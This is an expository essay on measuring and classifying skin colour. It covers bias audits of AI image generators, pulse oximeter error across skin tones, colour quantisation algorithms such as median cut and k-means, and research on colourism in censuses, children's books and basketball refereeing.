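A generated picture has no real skin to measure, so an auditor can measure only apparent colour. *Neutral Prompts* tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in the versions available in late January 2026. Each model produced 400 photorealistic images for each of four prompts, 3,200 in all. Before measuring skin, the analysis program evened out the contrast and corrected the colour balance by treating the brightest background pixels as white. It then matched each face to the nearest colour on each of several scales.

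| Prompt | Mean Monk tone, GPT | Mean Monk tone, Gemini | Fitzpatrick I–II, GPT | Fitzpatrick I–II, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 3.5 | 4.2 | 89% | 69% |
| a person | 3.5 | 5.1 | 94% | 28% |
| an individual | 3.9 | 4.5 | 90% | 51% |
| someone | 3.4 | 4.5 | 93% | 69% |

Face-analysis software labelled more than 96% of the people white, and it labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images Black. Even if the software made many mistakes, the defaults were far less varied than the world's population.

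The skin-tone figures are less reliable. The Fitzpatrick types have no standard colours, so the last two columns depend on the swatches used. The colour correction can also make skin look less yellow than it should if it treats a cream wall as white. Gender complicates the comparison between the two models. Gemini drew women 94% of the time and GPT drew men 71% of the time, and women's skin measured darker in both. *Neutral Prompts* suggests that blush and warm make-up explain part of this difference, so Gemini's darker averages may partly reflect cosmetics.

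*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* used more specific prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore", and asked for plain ID-style portraits, which should limit differences in lighting. The study generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts with Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. It then used a language model to label each person's apparent race and compared the results with US census figures.

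Stable Diffusion's racial mix was the furthest from the census, but it had the widest range of skin tones. Among people labelled Black, the average lightness (L\*) was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen, a difference that counting Black faces alone would not have shown.

Lighting probably explains some of the difference. The average of 31.5 is close to the darkest skin measured in the colorimeter study, so Stable Diffusion may well have drawn dark skin in dim light. Imagen's average comes from only 172 images, because so few of the roughly 15,000 were labelled Black.

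The study also found that Imagen's darkest faces looked more alike than its lighter ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, their average similarity was 0.41, compared with 0.18 for faces of medium lightness. But the darkest group had only 40 images, and a face-recognition model calculated the similarity. If that model was worse at telling dark-skinned people apart, it would have exaggerated the effect.

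### Pulse oximeters and US testing rules

Medical testing needs the true skin colour that photographs cannot supply. Pulse oximeters measure how red and infrared light, usually at 660 and 940 nanometres, vary with the pulse. *Melanometry* gives a formula by which melanin absorbs about 3.5 times as strongly at 660 nanometres as at 940. Melanin does not pulse, so in principle its effect should cancel out. But studies during the COVID-19 pandemic found that Black patients were three times as likely as white patients to have low blood oxygen that the device reported as normal. The exact cause is still unclear.

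Many of those studies recorded race rather than skin colour, which makes it hard to tell how far pigment is responsible. *Melanometry*, by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), therefore recommends measuring pigmentation with instruments. Visual scales may still be useful. *Modelling Skin Pigmentation Using the Monte Carlo Technique* cites a study of critically ill patients in which the Monk scale correlated most strongly with oximeter error.

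The FDA first warned about the problem in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025 it proposed new testing recommendations in the draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), citing skin pigmentation as one reason in its Federal Register notice (2025). It also asked makers of oximeters already on the market to check that the devices work equally well across skin tones and to submit the data. The FDA plans to publish a list of devices labelled as meeting that standard.

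None of this is in force. The draft is marked "not for implementation", and the final version will contain non-binding recommendations. Until the final version is published, the FDA guidance of March 2013 applies. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing the new version is a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, so the agency will publish it if resources permit.

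## Colour quantisation and the search for skin in images

The software that Lutz and colleagues used to search their border images for people began with colour quantisation, which reduces an image's colours to a small representative set called a palette.

A standard digital image can use about 16.8 million colours. In *Forty years of color quantization*, Celebi (2023) divides quantisation into two steps: choosing a palette and assigning every pixel to the nearest colour in it. A program can use the same palette for every image, much as an anthropologist used the same tiles for every person. The two best-known methods, median cut and k-means, instead work out a new palette for each image.

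### Choosing a palette

Paul Heckbert developed median cut, which *Color Image Quantization for Frame Buffer Display* (Heckbert, 1982) describes as cutting up a box. Each pixel is a point positioned by its red, green and blue values. The program draws the smallest box that holds all the points and cuts across its longest side at the median, so that about half of the pixels end up in each new box. It shrinks the new boxes to fit their contents and repeats the process until it has as many boxes as it needs colours. The average colour of each box goes into the palette.

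The k-means method starts with k colours, which can be rough guesses. It assigns every pixel to the nearest of them, replaces each colour with the average of its pixels, and repeats both steps until no pixel changes group. To find the nearest colour, it compares squared distances:

d = (difference in red)² + (difference in green)² + (difference in blue)².

Suppose an image has six pixels, four of brown skin and two of a blue shirt, and its palette is limited to two colours. Red has the widest range, from 40 to 200, so median cut sorts the pixels by red and puts three in each box. The average colours of the boxes are a greyish blue (80, 80, 110) and a brown (180, 130, 100). The table shows k-means starting from these two colours.

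| Pixel | RGB | Squared distance to greyish blue | Squared distance to brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin 1 | 200, 150, 120 | 19,400 | 1,200 |
| Skin 2 | 180, 130, 100 | 12,600 | 0 |
| Skin 3 | 160, 110, 80 | 8,200 | 1,200 |
| Skin 4 | 140, 90, 60 | 6,200 | 4,800 |
| Shirt 1 | 40, 60, 120 | 2,100 | 24,900 |
| Shirt 2 | 60, 90, 150 | 2,100 | 18,500 |

Median cut had put the darkest skin pixel, skin 4, in the same box as the shirt because it had to put three pixels in each box. That pixel is closer to the brown, so k-means moves it to the brown group. The new averages are (170, 120, 90) for the four skin pixels and (50, 75, 135) for the shirt. In the next round no pixel changes group, so the program stops. The total squared error has fallen from 12,800 to 7,100.

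Heckbert suggested this combination but found that k-means improved median cut's palettes only slightly. Celebi and Pérez-Delgado (2026) report in *Median cut color quantization algorithm* that later tests with faster versions of k-means showed significant improvements. The final palette can still depend on the starting colours, because k-means finds a solution that small changes cannot improve, even though a better one may exist.

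The palette's brown matches none of the four skin pixels because it is an average. An average is also closest to the colours that cover most of the image, and Celebi warns that rare colours can disappear when the palette is small. Suppose a brown face (96, 65, 52) falls into the same group as dark green bushes (40, 70, 40) that cover nine times as much of the image. The group's average is about (46, 70, 41), a green with no visible trace of the face's brown.

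### Reddish skin at the ends of the hue scale

Lutz and colleagues ran k-means in HSV. On its hue wheel, red is at both 0° and 360°, so two nearly identical reds can have very different hue numbers. A pinkish skin pixel of (200, 140, 130) has a hue of 8.6°. Swapping its green and blue values, to give (200, 130, 140), changes the hue to 351.4°. The two pixels look much alike and lie 17° apart on the wheel, but their hue numbers differ by about 343°.

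If a program treats hue as an ordinary number, it will probably put these two pixels in different groups. If it groups them together, their average hue is 180°. With the same saturation and value, that gives RGB (130, 200, 200), a pale turquoise. Reddish skin is most prone to this problem because its hues lie on both sides of 0°.

The remedy is to turn the angle into two ordinary coordinates before averaging:

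x = saturation × cos(hue), y = saturation × sin(hue).

Both pixels have a saturation of 35%, so their coordinates are (0.346, 0.052) and (0.346, −0.052). The average is (0.346, 0), which has the correct hue of 0°. Maitra (2026), in *Optimized k-means color quantization of digital images*, makes the same kind of conversion in another colour space, because k-means cannot work directly on an angle. Maitra also rescales the three coordinates to run from 0 to 1, so that those with larger numbers do not count for more.

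Lutz and colleagues do not mention either precaution, though they may have corrected for these problems in their code. OpenCV, the software library they used, normally stores hue as a number from 0 to 179, with each unit representing two degrees, and stores saturation and value from 0 to 255. A program that passes these numbers straight to k-means will split the reds and give the three coordinates unequal weight.

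Hue is also unreliable for very dark and very pale skin, where the red, green and blue values are almost equal. The darkest Monk colour is (41, 36, 32), which has an orange hue of 27°. If noise in the photograph changes it to (38, 36, 39), the hue changes to a violet 280°, although the pixel still looks almost black.

### Flagging people in images of the border

Lutz and colleagues were studying misleading and hateful images about migrants. There were too many images for people to interpret them all, so the team wanted software to help choose which ones to look at. The program makes a palette of four to six colours for each image, a range the team chose by trial. It then checks the palette for colours close to those of the Monk scale and flags the image if it may contain a person. Human coders classify the content of flagged images using a codebook that the team developed from the images.

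The program uses the Monk colours only to suggest that a person may be present, and the coders do not record anyone's skin tone. It therefore matters little whether someone matches tone 4 or tone 5. This avoids many of the problems of labelling skin tone, but the program can mistake other things for skin, since many are also brown, beige or nearly black.

Lutz and colleagues widened each Monk colour by 15% in both directions on every HSV axis to allow for shadow and lighting. They do not say whether this means 15% of the whole axis, which for hue is 54°, or 15% of the colour's own value. The difference is large, as these ranges for three of the ten Monk colours show.

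| Monk colour | Hue, saturation, value | Range if 15% of the whole axis | Range if 15% of the colour's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 30°, 7%, 96% | −24° to 84°, 0–22%, 81–100% | 26° to 35°, 6–8%, 82–100% |
| 5 | 36°, 30%, 84% | −18° to 90°, 15–45%, 69–99% | 31° to 41°, 26–35%, 72–97% |
| 10 (darkest) | 27°, 22%, 16% | −27° to 81°, 7–37%, 1–31% | 23° to 31°, 19–25%, 14–18% |

With the wide ranges, white paper and many dark jackets count as skin. The program must also treat −24° as 336°, or it will miss pinkish skin. With the narrow ranges, no hue below about 15° matches any of the ten colours, so the pinkish pixels described above would not count as skin. Sandy ground of (210, 185, 145) matches tone 5 with both sets of ranges, which is a problem for pictures of a desert border.

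It is also unclear what the program compares with these ranges. In one illustration, a doctored picture of Joe Biden giving a migrant a medal, a palette colour falls within the Monk range. Elsewhere the description refers to searching for pixels and for the ratios between colours. If the program checks only the palette, it will miss small faces whose colour has been averaged with other colours.

The team searched for hate symbols in a similar way. They took symbols from a database kept by the nonprofit Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, made a palette for each and looked for images with similar clusters of colour. The program flagged a photograph of two men wearing logos of the Proud Boys, a far-right US group, because it contained patches of yellow surrounded by a larger amount of black. The researchers acknowledge that this search would miss a logo in different colours.

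They also used colour to check for tampering. In a photograph of a woman holding a sign, the last line of text had very different colours from the other lines, and they concluded that someone had added it digitally. The difference supports the coders' suspicion but does not prove it, because a real line written with another pen could also differ in colour.

### What the error rates leave out

From a test of 2,000 images and five hate symbols, Lutz and colleagues report an error rate of about 18.4% for people in photographs and 9.6% for hate symbols in photographs and illustrations. The figure for people excludes distant crowd scenes in which nobody is individually visible. Most errors for people were false positives, where the program flagged a picture with nobody in it.

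An overall error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many images contained people. In a test of 2,000 photographs, for example, an error rate of 18.4% would mean 368 mistakes. If 1,600 of the photographs showed people, the colour search would be barely better than a program that flagged every photograph, which would make 400 mistakes. It would be much better if only 1,000 showed people, because flagging every photograph would then produce 1,000 mistakes.

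The same problem affects the hate-symbol figure more severely, because such symbols are probably uncommon. If 100 of 2,000 images contained one, a program that never flagged anything would be useless, but its error rate would be 5%, lower than 9.6%.

Lutz and colleagues do not give separate counts of false positives and missed images, or say who decided the correct answers. Flagging too many images is a less serious fault than flagging too few, because a coder can dismiss a wrongly flagged image in seconds but may never see a missed one if the team samples mainly from flagged images.

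They also do not break down the errors by skin tone, although they wanted to capture a wider range than existing tools do. A program could find most light-skinned people, miss many dark-skinned ones and still have the same overall rate. The reverse is also possible, since the ranges for the darkest Monk colours may match shadows and black clothing.

They also did not run a person detector on the same images for comparison. They acknowledge that existing tools such as Google's MediaPipe can identify people more accurately, but they prefer a colour-based method because it runs quickly on modest computers and does not depend on a recognition model that may have learned biases. They call it a non-machine-learning method, although computer scientists usually class k-means as unsupervised machine learning. Their distinction still holds in that k-means does not learn from labelled photographs of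 people. But the Monk colours and the 15% margin are also human choices that can favour some skin tones over others.

The evidence supports a modest use of the program, as a low-effort way to sort a large collection before people look at it. The researchers say it is not robust enough for fully automated analysis. Its flags would be an unreliable basis for estimating what share of the images show people.

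### Are brown and pink close in RGB?

RGB does not place ordinary browns and pinks close together, contrary to Lutz and colleagues' objection. The medium brown used earlier, (153, 102, 51), is 204 units from the standard web colour pink, (255, 192, 203). The greatest possible distance, from black to white, is 442.

A fairer test uses softer colours, such as those of skin. This one compares a light brown, (210, 180, 140), first with a dusty pink and then with a darker version of the same brown.

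| Compared with the light brown | RGB | Distance in RGB | Distance in CIELAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusty pink | 188, 143, 143 | 43 | 24 |
| Darker light brown | 185, 155, 115 | 43 | 9 |

The change to pink and the change in shade are equally large in RGB, but in CIELAB, which tracks human vision better, the change to pink is more than twice as large. Lutz and colleagues therefore exaggerate a real weakness. RGB distance can give a change of hue no more weight than a slight shadow, so a program that groups colours by RGB distance may mix browns with pinks.

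HSV separates these three colours. The two browns both have a hue of 34°, while the pink is at 0°. But a slightly cooler pink would have a hue of 352°, and a program that didn't account for hue wrapping around from 360° to 0° would greatly overstate its difference from the browns. CIELAB's coordinates have no such break.

*Colorchives*, an earlier project page by Lutz, gives as its problem that skin tones in RGB, especially darker ones, tend towards red. All ten Monk colours do have more red than green and more green than blue, but the darkest is nearly neutral, so the tendency does not simply grow stronger as skin gets darker.

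Switching to a colour space based on human vision does not always produce a better palette. Maitra quantised 148 varied images in three colour spaces and scored how well each result preserved the original. RGB was best in about half of the cases. CIE-XYZ usually did better with larger palettes, and CIE-LUV, a relative of CIELAB, was sometimes best with smaller ones. These results show that RGB is a reasonable default, but Maitra did not test HSV or the search for skin, so the study doesn't establish which space Lutz and colleagues should have chosen.

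### The claim of racist origins

Lutz and colleagues describe their work as reclaiming colour quantisation from its "racist origins". The history they offer as support, from Blumenbach to emoji, consists entirely of ways of classifying people or skin. They explain quantisation separately, citing engineering literature and giving no example of a racial scientist using the technique.

Quantisation came from signal processing. An electrical signal can take any value within a range, but a digital system can represent only a limited number of values, so engineers replace each part of the range with a single number. They wanted to choose the numbers that caused the least error. The survey *Digital Color Imaging* describes how the Linde–Buzo–Gray algorithm extended the Lloyd–Max method, an earlier solution to this problem, from one dimension to several. The extended algorithm is identical to k-means.

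According to Celebi and Pérez-Delgado, the term "colour quantisation" dates from 1972, when Jain and Pratt applied quantisation to colour images. They knew that red, green and blue should ideally be handled together, but for practical reasons they divided each separately into equal steps. This method wastes palette colours on parts of the colour space that hardly any pixels occupy.

Heckbert designed median cut to save memory. Displays of the time stored the picture in memory called a frame buffer, and many had only eight bits per pixel, enough for 256 colours at once. Dividing the colour space evenly produced visible bands on surfaces that should have looked smooth. In 1978, two groups had devised a method that kept the most common colours in an image, but it did badly with small palettes because it often neglected the less common ones. Heckbert first described median cut in his undergraduate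 thesis in 1980 and published it in a computer graphics journal in 1982.

In 1991 Orchard and Bouman, whom Lutz and colleagues cite, improved on median cut, which always cuts straight across the red, green or blue axis. According to *Digital Color Imaging*, Orchard and Bouman's method finds the group of colours that varies most in any single direction and cuts it across that direction, even if the cut is diagonal. It also gives extra weight to errors that viewers would notice.

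This history gives no evidence that colour quantisation has racist origins. The algorithm also works without any reference to skin. In the border study, the program searches for yellow and black when the researchers give it the colours of the Proud Boys logo, and it searches for skin only when they give it the Monk colours. Celebi lists skin detection as one of many applications of quantisation, along with image compression and removing haze from photographs.

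The skin colours came from the Monk scale, which has no documented descent from von Luschan's tiles or the Fitzpatrick types. Comparing pixels with ten skin colours does resemble comparing arms with von Luschan's 36 tiles. The resemblance may be a good reason to think carefully about the method, and it bears on the case for reclaiming it, but it is not evidence about where quantisation came from.

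### Skin colour in children's books

Other researchers have used k-means to study how pictures represent people. In *What We Teach About Race and Gender*, Adukia, Eble and colleagues (2023) examined 1,130 award-winning US children's books from the past century. They compared "Mainstream" books, which had won or been runners-up for the Newbery or Caldecott awards, with "Diversity" books, which had been recognised by awards for books about under-represented people.

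Most of the pictures were drawings, and ordinary face detectors are trained on photographs, so the researchers trained one on 5,403 illustrated faces. About 93% of its detections were faces, but it missed nearly a quarter of the faces in the pictures. Another program then marked the skin within each detected face.

The researchers used k-means to sort the skin pixels into five groups and discarded the two smallest, which tended to be shadows, highlights or bits of something other than skin. They converted the three remaining colours to CIELAB and averaged them, giving more weight to larger groups. Thong and colleagues instead discard the two darkest groups, whatever their size. Discarding the smallest groups removes small highlights as well as small shadows, but it keeps a shadow that covers half the face.

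Adukia and colleagues measured more than 44,000 faces and found that those in the Diversity books were darker on average and more varied than those in the Mainstream books. The mix of dark, medium and light faces in Mainstream books from the 2010s resembled that in Diversity books from the 1970s. Even among characters whom software assigned to the same race, those in Mainstream books had lighter skin, a difference that a count of characters by race would have missed.

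They also found that illustrators and photographers showed children with lighter skin than adults in both groups of books, and knew of no definitive biological reason for this. But they had used software to estimate which characters were children, and they note that it could have created some of the difference if it was more likely to classify light faces as children's.

An illustrator chooses the skin colour in a drawing, so there is no real skin colour for bad lighting to obscure. But some characters are blue, green or grey, and the researchers had to separate these from human colours with a rule based on red, green and blue values. They warn that the rule may have excluded some dark brown faces. They report similar patterns among the grey and unusually coloured faces, so the rule probably did not create the main result.

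### Coloured photographs of the "Orient"

Thomas Smits and Melvin Wevers applied k-means to whole photographs instead of skin. In *Coloring in the world of others* (2024), they compared photochromes and autochromes from 1890 to 1920. Printers made photochromes by adding colours to black-and-white photographs, while autochromes recorded colour directly from light. Smits and Wevers wanted to know whether printers had used colour to make the "Orient", the West's imagined version of the Middle East and Asia, look different from Europe.

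Researchers reduced each of about 18,000 photographs to sixteen colours. They then trained classifiers to sort the photographs using only those colours and examined which colours most affected the classifications.

| Task | Classifier's score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Photochrome or autochrome | 0.95 |
| "Orient" or West, photochromes | 0.93 |
| "Orient" or West, autochromes | 0.68 |

The second score alone would prove little, because deserts and forests have different colours. *A Clash of Colorful Worlds* (Smits, Wevers and Paklons, 2022), an early version of the study, used Egypt and Germany, whose landscapes differ greatly, to represent the two regions. The autochromes are a useful check, because if scenery explained the whole result, the classifier should have sorted them nearly as accurately.

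The comparison therefore suggests that printers' choices made the regions look more different. The comparison would be stronger if both collections showed the same places, since photographers may have chosen different subjects for each process. The number of training pictures could also affect the scores.

*Coloring in the world of others* concludes that autochromes gave a more objective picture of the region. The classifier's scores do not establish this, because a process that made every scene look slightly dull would also leave few colour differences to detect, without being objective. Smits and Wevers (2026), in *Orientalist pixels*, go further, stating that printers systematically used particular palettes to reinforce colonial stereotypes. The classifier's success is good evidence of a systematic difference in colour, but showing what the printers intended would require letters, instructions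 or other records from their workshops.

### Guessing skin colour from grey

Software can now add colour to photographs automatically, a job photochrome printers did by hand. The main example in *On AI colourisation* (Zeitlin-Wu, 2025) is DeOldify, a program released in 2018 that colours old photographs in seconds. The genealogy company MyHeritage offers a version to people who want to see their ancestors in colour.

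A black-and-white photograph records only how light or dark each point is. Many colours share the same lightness, so nobody can recover the original colours from the grey alone. In the 1980s, technicians colourising films divided each frame into regions and chose a colour for each region from 4,096 options, relying on familiar "memory colours" for grass, sky and skin. The DeOldify system instead learns from colour photographs which colours usually go with which objects. One part of the system adds colour, another is trained to distinguish the results from real colour photographs, and the first improves by producing results that the second misclassifies as real.

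Zeitlin-Wu describes a test in which Sam Goree, a data scientist, converted a 1943 colour photograph of a Black woman drilling into a military aircraft to black and white, then used DeOldify to recolour it. The new colours were duller than in the original, and the woman's skin was paler.

A shortage of dark-skinned people in the training photographs is one possible explanation. Goree proposed another, that when a program can't determine which of two likely colours is right, it may choose one in between. Suppose a grey patch with an L\* of 50 could be brown skin in bright light, with an a\* of 15 and a b\* of 25, or pale skin in shade, with an a\* of 10 and a b\* of 13. The average, with an a\* of 12.5 and a b\* of 19, is a weaker brown. The lightness is unchanged, but the woman's skin now looks closer to pale skin in shade. The two explanations can work together, because the mix of people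 in the training photographs affects which colours the program treats as likely.

Goree's test shows that DeOldify can make dark skin look paler. Zeitlin-Wu writes that it often does so, but one photograph cannot establish how often. A proper test would repeat the procedure on many colour photographs across the whole range of skin tones and measure the change in each.

People who colour photographs by hand also have to guess. *Past caring* (Riggs, 2025) discusses an 1863 portrait of two children, Isaac and Rosa, who had been enslaved in New Orleans. Abolitionists sold copies to fund the education of formerly enslaved people. A coloured version that became popular on Reddit in 2022 gave Rosa white skin, brown hair and blue eyes. The original photographer seems to have overexposed the picture slightly to emphasise her paleness, and a contemporary source called her blonde. The colouriser was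 therefore following a real cue, but the grey print could not show the colour of her skin or eyes.

Riggs argues that digital colourisation reinforces whiteness through the pictures people choose to colour and the way they talk about them. She interprets press coverage, colourisers' websites and online discussions, but does not measure whether colourisers generally lighten skin. She also points out that the colourising software DeOldify was trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of internet photographs in which some labels for people were racial slurs. The labels show how carelessly ImageNet's makers handled pictures of people, but the software could learn skin colours from the photographs without using the labels.

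Colourised versions of old photographs can also circulate without any notice that someone added the colour. Riggs found colourised photographs of the excavation of Tutankhamun's tomb in an art magazine and a Royal Mail brochure, neither of which acknowledged the colouring. A researcher who measures skin colour in such pictures is measuring the colouriser's guess, and no choice of algorithm or colour space can correct it.

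## Proposals to keep colour measurement and change its purpose

Skin-colour classification has a documented racist past, but some scholars want to keep it and use it to study discrimination. Lutz and colleagues are not reclaiming colour quantisation in this way, because it has no documented racist past.

The main argument for these proposals is that people discriminate by what they can see, so a study that ignores colour cannot detect discrimination by colour. Suppose an employer interviews 30% of White applicants, 30% of light-skinned Black applicants and 10% of dark-skinned Black applicants. If half of the Black applicants have dark skin, a researcher who records only race will find a 20% interview rate for Black applicants and miss that the whole penalty falls on those with dark skin. A researcher who records neither race nor skin tone will not detect any discrimination.

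Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, makes a related argument to computer scientists, using Bonilla-Silva's account of colourblind racism. One habit Bonilla-Silva describes is treating racial gaps as natural. For example, people may explain segregated neighbourhoods by a wish to live among others like themselves and leave out the history of discriminatory housing policy. Nobody can check such an explanation against data that omit race and colour. But Watson-Daniels asks researchers to attend to racial context, which does not always require measuring skin colour.

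### Du Bois and the variety of "types"

W. E. B. Du Bois, a sociologist and civil rights campaigner, compiled 363 photographs of Black Americans into albums for the 1900 Paris Exposition. He called most of the albums "Types of American Negroes". According to the Library of Congress page *African American Photos for Paris Exposition*, he believed that facts about Black life would discredit the race scientists who called Black people inherently inferior. The range of skin tones in the pictures also undercut the idea of a single "Negro type". The essay *W. E. B. Du Bois's Photographs for the 1900 Paris Exposition* (2000) interprets the albums as a challenge to the images of Black criminality that encouraged lynching.

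Du Bois then turned to physical anthropology. *W. E. B. Du Bois and American Anthropology* (Baker, 2022) recounts that Du Bois wrote to Franz Boas in 1905 while planning a conference on the "Negro Physique". He asked for the best research on the subject and offered "2000 Negro pupils and students who could be carefully measured". Boas replied that no particularly good work existed, and spoke in Atlanta the following May. In 1906 Du Bois described Black Americans by colour, using anthropological categories and types to show how varied they were. The conference's resolutions called for more health care and systematic research.

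Du Bois could use his types to refute the claim that Black Americans were all alike, but replacing one type with several still treats each person as a specimen of a type. His offer to Boas is also uncomfortable, because pupils would have found it hard to refuse their professor.

Boas had made a better statistical argument in 1905. He wrote that average mental ability differed much less between Black and White people than ability varied within either group. If so, a person's group is little help in predicting their ability, however many types the group contains. Yet in the same essay Boas listed a smaller brain among the characteristics of Black people. Du Bois also criticized the field, and in 1939 he called Black people "the football of Anthropology".

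### Caroline Bond Day's families

Caroline Bond Day, a former student of Du Bois, used the methods of physical anthropology to study people she knew. According to *Caroline Bond Day (1889–1948)* (Curwood, 2012), many scholars of the time expected children of Black and White ancestry to be malformed, and Day set out to prove them wrong. In *A Study of Some Negro-White Families in the United States* (1932), she reported that such children had some characteristics of each race and were entirely normal.

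Day collected family histories and photographs from more than 300 families, including her own. The families were mostly friends and acquaintances who shared her hopes for equality, but Ardizzone (2006), in *'Such fine families'*, notes that they were often suspicious of anthropology. Because they trusted Day, she got information that a stranger would have struggled to get. She recorded ancestry in fractions of "blood" and described herself as 7/16 Negro, 1/16 Indian and 8/16 White.

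Curwood points out that Day chose members of the "best families" to present what she thought was the best image to White readers. How much this weakens her study depends on the claim she was answering. A few hundred healthy families would refute the claim that racial mixing always produced malformed children, however she had chosen them. She would have needed a representative sample and a comparison group to refute the claim that mixing made problems more common.

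Day's fractions of blood are a more basic weakness. They depend on the idea that races are distinct ingredients, which is close to what her opponents believed. They are also a poor guide to appearance, as Davenport's twins had shown. Day also needed the approval of her Harvard supervisor, Earnest Hooton, who was a eugenicist.

### Sisters and brothers in the US census

Recent studies use colour to examine how people were treated. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone*, from October 2026, uses US censuses from 1870 to 1920, when officials went door to door and recorded African Americans as either "Black" or "Mulatto", the census term for people of mixed ancestry. The officials seem to have judged by appearance. Under a rule based on ancestry, every child with one "Black" and one "Mulatto" parent would have been classed as "Mulatto", but officials recorded between 34% and 53% of these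 children as "Black".

Lighter-skinned African Americans were better off on average, but their families also tended to have more money and live in places with more opportunities. To separate these causes, the researchers looked for families in which an official had classified two sisters, or two brothers, differently. They found 35,992 such families, with about 54,000 sisters and 50,000 brothers, and traced many of the children to later censuses. The reasoning is simple if a person's outcome is written as

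outcome = family background + effect of perceived tone + everything else.

Subtracting one sibling's outcome from the other's removes the effect of their shared family background. Averaged over many pairs, the remaining difference estimates the effect of perceived skin tone, provided that the siblings do not also differ systematically in other ways that affect the outcome.

| Advantage of people recorded as "Mulatto" over those recorded as "Black" | All African Americans | Same-sex siblings |
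|---|---|---|
| Women's schooling | 0.7 years | 0.2 years |
| Women's chance of being married | 3.0 percentage points | 4.3 percentage points |
| Men's schooling | 0.9 years | little or none |
| Men's income | 13.6% | little or none |
| Schooling of men's wives | 0.8 years | little or none |

The darker sisters who married had husbands with half a year less schooling and probably about 2% lower earnings. The researchers suggest that men's preference for lighter-skinned women caused the marriage gap, and that parents may have invested less in darker daughters. They cannot tell from their data how much each explanation contributed.

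The gaps nearly vanished among brothers. Even at the upper end of the study's uncertainty range, a man's own perceived tone explained only 35% of the income gap, or about 5% of income. Most of the gap came from differences between families, many of which probably stemmed from slavery and earlier discrimination. White men earned 68.6% more than men who had been recorded as "Mulatto", so the line between White and Black mattered far more for men's earnings in this period than differences in colour among African Americans.

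Although this result does not show the expected penalty, it strengthens the case for recording tone. Without the two colour labels, nobody could have found that sisters and brothers fared differently, or that colour mattered less for brothers than the overall averages suggest.

The labels measure perception, which is appropriate for studying discrimination. However, other research in the same period found that officials' choice of label was associated with a person's occupation, so success could lead officials to record someone as lighter. Using labels from childhood reduces this problem. Random labelling mistakes would also make real gaps look smaller. But siblings labelled "Mulatto" were more likely to appear as White in later censuses, by about as much as in the whole population, so the labels probably captured real differences in appearance.

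The evidence on African Americans in later decades is mixed. One analysis found that light-skinned workers earned 23% more per hour than dark-skinned workers in the early 1990s. Another found that gaps in education and work had shrunk for people born after 1950, though critics said it included too few light-skinned people in the later years.

### Colour and income in Latin America

In several Latin American surveys, interviewers match each respondent's face to a printed palette of skin colours so that researchers can compare incomes by tone as well as by racial label. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* summarises a 2026 analysis by Guillermo Woo-Mora, who compared people with their immediate neighbours and adjusted for demographic differences. These adjustments reduced the income gap between lighter- and darker-skinned people by about two-thirds, so a 30% gap, for example, would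 shrink to about 10%.

Woo-Mora found that income fell sharply between light and medium skin, but varied less between medium-dark and very dark skin. A study that grouped light and medium tones together, or assumed the same loss of income at every step on the scale, would therefore miss much of the penalty.

Brazilian researchers have also compared siblings, using the colour categories in national surveys instead of a palette. Rangel (2015) found that lighter-skinned children received slightly more education than their siblings. Francis-Tan (2016) found that siblings' skin tone correlated with education and success at work.

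Cornwell and colleagues (2017) found that the same Brazilian worker earned more from an employer who recorded him as White than from one who recorded him as non-White. This rules out differences between workers as the explanation, but pay could have affected the recorded race, if employers are more likely to see a well-paid worker as White.

### Referees in women's basketball

Price and Wolfers found that players in American men's professional basketball received more fouls when more of the referees were of another race. The finding reached the front page of the *New York Times* in 2007, and a follow-up study found that the bias then disappeared. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (Colombe, Krumer and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened in the women's league, the WNBA, whose referees might not have been biased in the first place. The study tested both race labels and measured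 skin tone on the same people.

They analysed 2,359 games from 2004 to 2014, with 505 players and 69 referees. The league assigned three referees to each game without regard to the players' race. The researchers classified everyone as Black or non-Black twice, once with software and once with human raters. They also calculated the lightness (L\*) of each face from one photograph, using the method that Adukia and colleagues had developed for children's books. They measured how far each player's lightness was from each referee's and averaged the three differences. To allow for playing style, they compared each player with herself over a season.

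From 2004 to 2006, neither race nor skin tone had a detectable effect. From 2007 to 2010, players received fewer fouls from referees who looked less like them.

| Measure, 2007–2010 | Change in fouls per 40 minutes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Race, classified by software | −0.18 | 0.205 |
| Race, classified by human raters | −0.26 | 0.046 |
| Skin tone, per unit of difference in L\* | −0.020 | 0.003 |

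The first two rows show how much more a Black player's fouls are estimated to change than a non-Black player's when an entirely non-Black crew replaces an entirely Black one. The p-value is the chance of finding an effect at least this large if there were none. A difference in skin tone 10 units larger meant 0.2 fewer fouls per 40 minutes, about 4% of the average of 4.56. By 2011 to 2014, the effect had disappeared.

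Colombe and colleagues call this overcorrection. They think the publicity made referees unconsciously lenient towards players unlike themselves. The timing is consistent with this, but other changes in the league around 2007 could also have played a part. Of the 39 referees whom the researchers could study individually, six called significantly more fouls on players whose skin differed from theirs and seven called significantly fewer. Chance alone would produce about two such results in total.

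The study is weaker evidence that measuring skin tone uncovers patterns that race labels miss. Tone gave the clearest result, but race labels assigned by people gave a result in the same direction, and the two race estimates differ by less than their margins of error. The L\* measure is also closely related to race, with Black players averaging 45 and the others 64, although Colombe and colleagues argue that it isolates skin tone. The main models use either race or tone, not both. A better test would compare darker and lighter Black players within the same model.

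One photograph per person is also an unreliable basis for L\*, because cameras differ so much. The measure ignores whether the player or the referees are darker, so a light-skinned player with dark-skinned referees counts the same as the reverse. The study therefore does not show a penalty for dark skin.

### Conditions for reusing colour

Lutz and colleagues want researchers who reuse colour methods to know the methods' history. This is sensible, but it only helps if the history is accurate, and parts of their account are wrong.

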